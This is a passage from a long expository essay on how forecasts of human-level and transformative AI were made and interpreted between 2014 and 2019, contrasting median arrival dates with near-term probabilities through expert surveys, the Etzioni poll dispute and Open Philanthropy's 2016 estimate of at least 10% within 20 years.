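# Acting on the chance of early transformative AI instead of a predicted date, 2014 to 2019

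## What forecasts of human-level AI looked like around 2014

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level artificial intelligence since the field began in the 1950s. By the early 2010s, a small group of funders and researchers worried that such AI might do great harm, and whether to work on that danger yet seemed to depend on when it would arrive. Between 2014 and 2019, some of them stopped relying on a best-guess year and argued that a modest probability of arrival within one or two decades was enough to justify starting work immediately. The central statement of this view was Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which he estimated at least a 10% chance of what he called transformative AI within 20 years. At the time, Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving.

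The argument grew out of dissatisfaction with the forecasts then available, and those forecasts make more sense with a little vocabulary.

### Arrival distributions

A forecaster who is unsure when a given kind of AI will first appear can spread probability over the possible years. The result is an arrival distribution. Here is an invented example that someone might have written at the end of 2014.

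| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 10% | 10% |
| 2025–2034 | 25% | 35% |
| 2035–2044 | 20% | 55% |
| 2045–2054 | 10% | 65% |
| 2055–2064 | 5% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | – |

The mode is the most likely period, here 2025–2034. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks human-level AI is 50% likely to have arrived. The cumulative probability passes 50% about three-quarters of the way through 2035–2044, so the median is around 2042. Similarly, the 10th percentile is the date by which the probability reaches 10%, here the end of 2024. The 90th percentile is after 2064, or doesn't exist if the forecaster puts more than 10% on "never".

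A mean is harder to obtain, because calculating it requires a date for every outcome, and "never" has no date. It is also very sensitive to late dates. Moving 3% of the probability from the 2040s to the year 3000 would make the mean almost thirty years later but barely change the median.

This forecaster's near-term probability, the chance of arrival within a stated window, is 35% for twenty years. The forecaster could truthfully report that the most likely decade is 2025–2034, that the median date is 2042, or that the chance of arrival within twenty years is 35%. A listener would get a rather different sense of urgency from each report.

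### AGI, HLMI and transformative AI

Forecasters around 2014 were predicting different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually meant a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can do. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a poll of AI experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) defines an HLMI as one that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". They wanted a definition based on what a machine can do, and they wanted to avoid both the phrase "human-level", which tends to provoke resistance, and any term that respondents would already associate with one camp. They later thought they might have done better to specify what "most" meant, and whether it referred to all professions or to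 the ones that most working people have.

Luke Muehlhauser's 2015 review for Open Philanthropy, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, defined HLMI as AI that matches the median-skilled paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He presented these numbers as adjustable. Someone interested in the job market might ask about replacing workers in 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might ask only about a few skills, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, at the level of the 90th-percentile worker and at any price. These events could happen many years apart, and few published forecasts made clear which one the forecaster meant.

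Karnofsky's term starts from consequences. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a development satisfies if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could, without human help, do everything human scientists need to do to develop some other technology, where that technology later gets wide credit as the main driver of such a change.
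- AI systems that could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its total wages.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a change.

Neither definition strictly implies the other. Karnofsky thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too, and he used the detailed one for predictions.

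Karnofsky did not require transformative AI to match every human ability because a few abilities might be enough. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enormously and still fall well short of AGI. He wanted to count such systems partly because their benefits and risks might differ from those of a fully general machine and still deserve attention. His view of the timing also depended on there being many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which do not involve reproducing most of what a human brain does. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on forecasting at Open Philanthropy, gave a similar account in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview. She said the term let people refer to what they cared about without first settling whether it would be one unified program or whether it could have feelings.

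Forecast dates depend on the term used. Karnofsky expected that any AGI or HLMI would likely count as transformative, while some transformative AI would be neither. If so, transformative AI should be at least about as likely as HLMI by any given year, and a survey about HLMI gives a rough lower bound on its probability. The definitions treat cost differently, however. Karnofsky's test about jobs requires costs close to those of human labour, Müller and Bostrom's definition doesn't mention cost, and Muehlhauser's version allows a machine thousands of times more expensive than the worker it matches. Such a machine would not transform the labour market until it became much cheaper.

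### The survey of the most-cited researchers

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to 549 people in four groups: the participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, the participants in two conferences on AGI, the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 living AI authors with the most citations on Microsoft Academic Search (the "TOP100"). Of these, 170 people (31%) replied, including 29 of the TOP100.

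Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. The TOP100 answered as follows.

| Probability that HLMI exists | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

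The figure of 2050 is a median of medians. Each respondent's 50% year is the median of that person's own distribution, and 2050 is the median of those years. It does not describe what any one expert believed or show how far apart the experts were. The standard deviation of the 50% years, a measure of their scatter, was 110 years, while their mean was only 59 years ahead.

A few very late answers probably account for much of this. Müller and Bostrom point out that outliers could only pull the mean later, since respondents chose from years between 2012 and 5000. Respondents could also answer "never", but the averages exclude those answers. Across all four groups, two people answered "never" to the 10% question, seven to the 50% question and 28 to the 90% question. Treating "never" as a very late date would have moved the 90% median later.

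Of the 100, 71 did not reply, which could bias the results if people who think HLMI is remote or the idea confused were less likely to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom picked 17 of the TOP100 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Two answered, and both expected HLMI earlier than the group's mean and median. Their answers are evidence against such a bias, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that two people are very little to go on.

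The table above takes its figures from the full paper. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a page from a research project on AI forecasting, follows Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and instead gives the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the medians for all four groups combined, so a copying error seems likely.

Other polls did not all agree on when human-level AI would arrive. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people estimated when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Answers also depended on how the question was worded. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the past 20 years. Their answers implied a wait of about two centuries, according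 to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a set of notes for an online discussion of Bostrom's book.

Müller and Bostrom aimed to "gauge the perception" among experts and did not offer the dates as well-founded predictions. They still thought the answers were reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) before it was too late. That conclusion holds even if 2050 is wrong, provided there is a serious chance of arrival within decades.

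### Muehlhauser's case for wide uncertainty

Muehlhauser already distrusted predicted dates for human-level AI in 2013, when he was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. His essay for MIRI that year, *When Will AI Be Created?*, begins with dates then appearing in the press, including a prediction by Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* that AIs would be as smart as humans by 2040. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarizes the essay's argument. Informed people's estimates ranged from a few decades to a thousand years. Surveys probably over-sampled optimists, and experts do badly at this kind of task. Hardware trends left out software, whose progress is uneven and hard to measure. Events such as an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or a change in commercial incentives could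 speed up or slow down progress. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than a hundred.

Some data supported him. A year earlier, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive in *How we're predicting AI—or failing to* (2012). The experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

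In a review for Open Philanthropy, written in October 2015 and revised three times in 2016, Muehlhauser found that most surveys had at least one of three problems: the respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were HLMI enthusiasts, or were chosen because they were easy to reach. Only the TOP100 poll avoided all three. Even there, he suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems impossible without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of past predictions, he thought the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year. Such a habit would produce that pattern, and the resulting forecasts would carry little information about AI. When he went back to the original sources in 2016, he found that about 70% of the individual forecasts on the chart came from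 three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

He did not dismiss the experts altogether. They might have agreed that HLMI was at least a century off, and they had not.

Extrapolating hardware trends looked more promising, since an earlier study of past technology forecasts had found that quantitative trends were usually more accurate than expert judgement. This means estimating how much computation a human brain performs and projecting when that much computing power will become affordable. The answers Muehlhauser collected varied widely. One approach, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that the hardware was already available for about $3 an hour, while another put the key date between 2042 and 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude.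 Better algorithms can also make up for weaker hardware, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Every allowance for the difficulty of software that he had seen seemed to be based on intuition. He noticed that hardware projections and expert surveys gave similar dates, but the experts may have been partly repeating the widely known projections of Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

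A third method was to list the capabilities that current systems lacked, such as hierarchical planning or long-term memory, and guess the shortest time in which anyone could develop them. Muehlhauser knew of no one who did this with much more than intuition. He still used it as part of his reasoning when he confidently predicted that there would be no HLMI within 10 years.

Muehlhauser wrote that all this added up to "very little". His own 70% interval for the arrival of HLMI ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable and uncertain. It was unstable because, if he forgot his answer and somebody asked again, he might as easily say 15 to 90 years, or 10 to 150. It was uncertain because he had little confidence in the probabilities themselves. He might give 50% both to a fair coin landing heads and to a major European war within 40 years, but he had a clear idea of how to arrive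 at the number only for the coin.

The interval also does not show how likely HLMI was to arrive soon, which would matter most to somebody deciding whether to start work. A 70% interval leaves 30% of the probability outside its ends, and Muehlhauser did not say how that 30% divides. An even split would mean a 15% chance of HLMI within 10 years, which is hard to reconcile with a confident prediction that it would not come by then. Perhaps most of the 30% lay beyond 120 years. The interval also does not show how much probability falls between years 10 and 20.

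### Planning from a best-guess year

A funder in 2015 who wanted a single year from these forecasts could have got answers two or three decades apart, depending on the arithmetic. The TOP100 survey gives even odds by 2050 if one takes the median answer, or by 2072 if one takes the mean. Muehlhauser gave a range of 10 to 120 years with no central estimate. The arithmetic midpoint of that range is 65 years, which points to 2080. The geometric midpoint, which suits a quantity that might be off by a factor of three either way, is about 35 years, which points to 2050. Plans such as training researchers or founding a field of study take perhaps ten or twenty years to produce results, so the date shifts by more than the length of the plans and is no use for scheduling them.

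Later forecasts moved even more. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Ord adds that a single year misleads even when the distribution behind it is sensible, and suggests that almost everyone told "4 years" would hear "between 3 and 5". His example is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose distribution for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has its mode in 2028 and its median in 2030. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by the mode, and a 10% chance that the wait will exceed 25 years.

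People who drew this lesson still produced median dates. In the year of Karnofsky's 10% estimate, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked new respondents a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, with a refined definition of HLMI. Karnofsky himself returned to dates in his 2021 Cold Takes post *AI Timelines*, where he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

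## How a median date and a near-term probability can come apart

In 2021, Karnofsky had to give both a near-term probability of transformative AI and a median date, because nobody could have worked out one from the other. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the chance of arrival is 50%, but that 50% can be spread in any way over the years before it. If the median is 40 years away, the chance of arrival within 20 years could be anything from zero to 50%.

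### Two curves with the same median

Suppose one forecaster thinks human-level AI needs a discovery that could come at any time, so each year until the AI arrives, it has the same chance, h, of arriving. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is then (1 − h)^t. If the median is 40 years, then (1 − h)^40 = 0.5, so h is about 1.7%. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 years is the square root of 0.5, or 71%, which leaves a 29% chance that it arrives within 20 years.

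A second forecaster extrapolates the price of computing power and expects human-level AI when the price falls to a certain level. The forecast is a bell curve centred 40 years from now, with a standard deviation of 10 years. This gives about a 2% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, because the 20-year mark is two standard deviations before the centre. A less confident forecaster with the same centre but a standard deviation of 20 years would put the chance at 16%.

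The median can also be calculated from a near-term probability, here 10% within 20 years. On the bell curve with a 10-year standard deviation, the 10% point falls 1.28 standard deviations before the centre, so the median is about 33 years away. With a constant yearly chance h, (1 − h)^20 = 0.9, so h is about 0.5% and the median is about 132 years away.

| Shape of the distribution | Median | Chance within 20 years |
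|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance of 1.7% | 40 years | 29% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 10 years | 40 years | 2% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 10 years | 33 years | 10% |
| Constant yearly chance of 0.5% | 132 years | 10% |

Of the forecasters in the second and fourth rows, the one with a median of 132 years sounds far more relaxed than the one with a median of 40, but gives more than four times the chance of arrival within 20 years. A forecaster could even give a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years and have no median date, by putting 60% on "never".

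As years pass without transformative AI, the probability that it arrives in the next 20 years stays at 29% under a constant yearly chance, and the median stays 40 years away. Under the bell curve, that probability rises from 2% at the start to about 16% after ten years and about 49% after twenty.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

A public dispute over AI risk in 2016 was largely about this difference. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, objected to news coverage of the dangers described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and to Bostrom's reliance on surveys for data about timing. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people it honours for significant contributions, usually over a decade or more.

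The poll's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of the Fellows had placed superintelligence there. He concluded that few experts saw it as a threat to humanity.

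The magazine then ran a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered them gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would be bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity.

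Russell was himself one of the 80 Fellows. He had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried about superintelligent AI, so Etzioni's inference failed for at least one of the people it was about. It also failed for Bostrom, who had written that the medians in his own surveys put too little probability on late dates. He wrote in his book that its argument does not depend on AI being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", or on anyone's ability to predict the date precisely. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

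They also had a historical example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction.

Etzioni's response of 2 November 2016 was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his article had supplied. He wrote that "time will tell" about their remaining differences. He did not address the objection that a person can expect superintelligence to be more than 25 years away and still think it dangerous.

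In Etzioni's poll, no Fellow expected superintelligence within ten years and very few expected it within 25, which is good evidence against the claim that the field's leaders thought it was imminent. But the poll contains almost no information about the near-term probability. A Fellow who gave a 35% chance of arrival within 25 years would have had to tick "more than 25 years", and so would a Fellow who gave 1%. If each Fellow ticked the period that contained their own median date, the group's average probability of arrival within 25 years could be anywhere from about 4% to about 54%. The average is lowest if the six Fellows who expected arrival within 25 years each gave it exactly 50% and everyone else gave it zero, and highest if those six were certain and everyone else gave it just under 50%.

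This ignorance also limits Dafoe and Russell's argument. They were right that Etzioni's results were consistent with Müller and Bostrom's, but Etzioni's results were loose enough to be consistent with nearly anything, including a field in which most people thought superintelligence within 25 years was practically impossible. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a more useful figure, the year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of HLMI. The median for the most-cited researchers was 2024, but respondents expected superintelligence to follow HLMI by up to 30 years. Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but one case can't show how often that happens.

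Dafoe and Russell's main argument did not need a high near-term probability, because it rested on the size of the danger and the value of starting well in advance. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made this point more bluntly. Its two writers expected HLMI later than most AI scientists did, and they said explicitly that they were not relying on its arrival within two decades. They wanted more research immediately because they thought making such systems safe would probably take several decades. Someone who accepts that estimate can be indifferent to whether the near-term probability is 2% or 29%, but the difference matters to someone who thinks the necessary work would take ten years.

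### What surveys show about the near term

A survey can do better than Etzioni's by asking for the near-term probability directly. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers in May and June 2016 who had published the previous year at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. They defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions".

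The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability, and fitted a smooth curve through them. They then averaged the curves year by year. The 10% is therefore a mean of probabilities, and a typical researcher may not have given 10%. The mean would be the same if one respondent in ten were certain that HLMI would arrive within 9 years and the other nine ruled it out. Respondents did disagree widely. The combined forecast reached 50% after 30 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and after 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Seniority and citation counts made no detectable difference.

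Respondents gave their three points in one of two ways. Some gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the probability for fixed numbers of years ahead, such as 10, 25 and 50. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers in both formats, but asking for years produced earlier forecasts. A regression in the 2016 data implies that asking for years shortened the predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI by roughly 30%. Earlier research had found similar differences but had not clearly established which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

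The gap was larger when the survey ran again in 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years when respondents supplied years and within 34 when they supplied probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers from that survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, while those asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. The probability for the same 20-year window was therefore 30% or 50%, depending on the question format.

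Another change of wording, asking a random subset of respondents about "full automation of labor", mattered far more. This is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 respondents gave it a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. That is close to the constant yearly chance in the last row of the first table above, so a high near-term probability with a very distant median does occur in actual forecasts. In 2023 the date for a 50% chance was 2116 for full automation of labor, against 2047 for HLMI.

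These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also followed several others, including one that asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about that occupation first may well have led people to give later dates.

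Adamczewski's figures show how this affects the near-term probability. When asked for probabilities, respondents in 2023 gave these chances of arrival within 20 years.

| Event | Median answer | Mean answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 30% | 35% | 4% to 75% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2% | 12% | 0% to 30% |

The first row clearly shows that AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance within 20 years. In the second row, the mean reaches 10% but the median does not. One argument for the mean is that a person with no idea which respondent to believe should average their probabilities, which gives a lot of weight to a minority with high estimates. The median is safer if some of the high estimates are careless or come from people who misread the question. Adamczewski preferred the median in his own analysis but had very low confidence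 that it was an improvement.

The curve-fitting adds a smaller problem, because the curves that Grace and colleagues used have two adjustable parameters and can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that the worst fits missed a respondent's 10% or 90% point badly but never the 50% point, so the method was more accurate for the median than for the early years. More flexible curves changed the combined results only slightly. He advised summarising the survey with two points on the distribution instead of a single median year. His own summary, which merges the questions about tasks and occupations, is a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that leaves out much of the disagreement, since a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

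The median and the early part of the distribution have also moved differently between survey waves. From 2016 to 2022, the year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2025 to 2029, while the 50% year moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, the 50% year moved 13 years earlier, but the 10% year moved only two years earlier, to 2027.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the newest survey wave, from 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One of its forecasts already looks far too late. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The median alone doesn't show how unlikely that would have been, because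 it leaves out how the probability is spread over the years. With a constant yearly chance and a median of 2054, a solution by September 2026 had a probability of about 4%. On a bell curve with the same median and a 10-year standard deviation, it had a probability of about 0.3%. A solution by that date could therefore be bad luck for the first forecast, but would come close to refuting the second.

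Answers also depend on who takes part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different pool, loosely "junior AI professionals", half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were far more cautious in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median forecast for AGI as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the chance by 2039 falls to roughly 20% and the 50% date moves to about the late 2050s. These adjustments are only rough because the figures are medians across different people.

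Katja Grace, who has led every wave of the AI Impacts survey, defends its sampling in *FAQ*, a 2025 post about the survey's methods, but calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She still thinks they matter, because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and because any policy relies on somebody's guess. Her view seems about right for the near-term probability too. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers did not treat the chance of arrival within 20 years as negligible, but they can't establish whether that chance was 5% or 30%.

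### Kokotajlo's distribution

Even one person's carefully stated forecast can mislead in the same way, so better surveys would not remove the difficulty. Kokotajlo is well known for expecting powerful AI soon, and his early 2026 distribution had a mode of 2028 and a median of 2030. But its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, as Ord reports in his essay for Forethought, so Kokotajlo gave a one in five chance that the date would fall outside that range.

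Ord divides the same distribution by US presidential term. The term then under way gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after 13%, and all later terms together 24%. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears these figures and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "4 years".

Ord also suspects that much of the disagreement over short and long timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, while another stresses that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038. Etzioni and Russell may have been doing much the same in 2016, but we can't tell from Etzioni's poll.

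In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. In November, the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mainly because an outside evaluator had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. The November update gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, whereas Kokotajlo's earlier distribution gave at most 27%. A reader who took only "2027" from the update would miss the 35–65% probability that its forecasters still assign to 2028 or later.

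## Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate: at least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky based his 10% estimate mainly on long private conversations with three young machine learning researchers, and on a list they were compiling of important kinds of reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. He learned far more this way than he could have from a survey, but his readers could see very little of what he learned.

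### From "some time this century" to a number

Nine months earlier, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gave no probability of its own. It was a brief review by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded and from which Open Philanthropy grew. GiveWell's staff thought it plausible that people would develop systems able to do many or all human cognitive tasks "some time this century". They noted that many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, but they had not vetted those answers and thought it would be hard to do so. They guessed that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, but still favoured preparing because the danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely large.

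Karnofsky wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had significantly changed his mind about timing during 2015. The same document describes another change, which may explain why he was willing to base a forecast on the views of a few friends. In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic would have recognised experts, and that if they ignored the risks of advanced AI, they probably had strong arguments against worrying. He then moved to San Francisco, met more people who worked on AI, and came to think that most of their colleagues had never engaged with the subject. By early 2015 he believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise on these risks, although there were experts on machine learning, and he no longer expected an established authority to settle such questions for him.

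The claim he published on 6 May 2016 has two parts:

- The probability of transformative AI within 20 years is at least 10%. Karnofsky called this view moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or more.
- He was highly confident that such an investigation would arrive at 1% or more.

Both numbers are lower bounds, so someone who thought the probability was 40% could accept both. They are also predictions about where more research would lead, so neither would be proved wrong if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036. Karnofsky thought his best guess was very unlikely to fall below 10% without at least another 6 to 12 months of work. He warned that estimating the probability at all might be "an entirely futile exercise", but he published a number because it affected how highly his organisation would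 rank the cause.

### Three advisers and a list of open problems

The three researchers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei and Steinhardt had been GiveWell's main advisers for the 2015 review. According to Open Philanthropy's notes to the 2016 post, Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. Olah had co-written a widely noticed paper on visualising what happens inside neural networks. Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford with nine papers at prominent computer science conferences. All three were close friends of Karnofsky, who had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible. He acknowledged that they were junior and were not a representative sample of the field, but he could take part in many very detailed discussions and listen in on others.

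For several months before the post, the three had been writing a document on what they called "core open problems", types of reasoning that seem important and that people can evidently do, but that researchers had not yet reproduced. The document also covered lines of research that might lead to progress on each one. To widen the range of opinion, Open Philanthropy invited them to meet three more early-career researchers from leading institutions at its offices, and all six then refined the document together. Karnofsky hoped they would publish it but left the decision to them.

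Karnofsky reported the group's conclusions only in outline. It was not clear that the list of problems was very long, though the group might well have missed many. Some problems might share a solution, and many might yield to further improvements in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most recent progress. None clearly required many breakthroughs, decades of trial and error or further study of the brain. Unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) could turn out to be very hard and slow the field dramatically, but Karnofsky saw no reason to be confident that it would. Taken together, the participants' estimates implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

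Most of these findings amount to a failure to identify an obstacle, so their value as evidence depends on whether the group would have noticed one. Karnofsky used meat grown from stem cells to show that such an exercise can give a discouraging answer. He could identify several hard steps in developing it, some involving long delays for experiments and regulatory approval. He gave at most a 5% chance that such meat would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. He gave the same figure for a cancer drug that worked against many cancers as well as Gleevec does against a few. Both estimates excluded cases in which AI itself brought about the advance, and both were lower than the 10% minimum he gave for transformative AI.

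The comparison is less helpful if nobody can recognise the obstacles in AI in advance. In his study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field's early years, which says that the first AI researchers did not know how people think, but that most of them regarded this as a minor problem they would overcome within a few years. The group of six knew how that turned out, but they could still have been making a similar mistake.

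Karnofsky had tried the exercise himself and found his intuitions about difficulty far behind his advisers'. For example, creativity had seemed to him mysterious and distinctively human. They told him that once a system has a good model of a problem and of how to judge solutions, finding original solutions is no longer a major challenge. Commentators had recently described some moves by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as creative. This is a reason to prefer specialists' judgement to laypeople's, but not to prefer these six specialists to others.

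Karnofsky would ideally have gathered leading researchers from many parts of the field for long discussions, then used something like the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. Muehlhauser had recommended a similar exercise that included some AI scientists who had given very different answers to surveys. Karnofsky doubted that such people would give up the time, and thought that recruiting them might take years even if they were willing.

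### A few general methods or many specialised ones

A short list of open problems is more believable if a few algorithms can perform many intellectual functions. Karnofsky distinguished between these functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, and the algorithms that perform them. Many people he spoke to assumed that each function would need its own algorithm. A machine scientist would then need separate algorithms for reading the literature, spotting good questions and designing experiments, and researchers would have to discover them one at a time. Others suspected that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms with slight changes, and that AI could do the same. Karnofsky thought the evidence from neuroscience and AI was compatible with either view or with something in between.

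He saw a "live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI. The simple calculation below, which is not his, shows how much the chance of getting enough breakthroughs within 20 years depends on the number needed. It assumes that breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning come at random times and that each one supplies something necessary.

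| Breakthroughs needed | If one comes every 20 years on average | If one comes every 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |

Someone who expected one breakthrough every 20 years, and gave even odds that exactly two would be enough, would get a 13% chance from that case alone, but someone who thought AI needed five or more would stay well below 10% even at the faster rate. Real research doesn't fit this model exactly, because people work on many problems at once and a growing field should produce breakthroughs more often. Still, a reader who believed AI would need many specialised algorithms had good reason to reject Karnofsky's 10%, and Karnofsky could not show that this reader was wrong.

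He did have some recent evidence for general methods. Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy had hired to survey the field, compiled a list of advances that had impressed or surprised academic researchers. The main ones were these:

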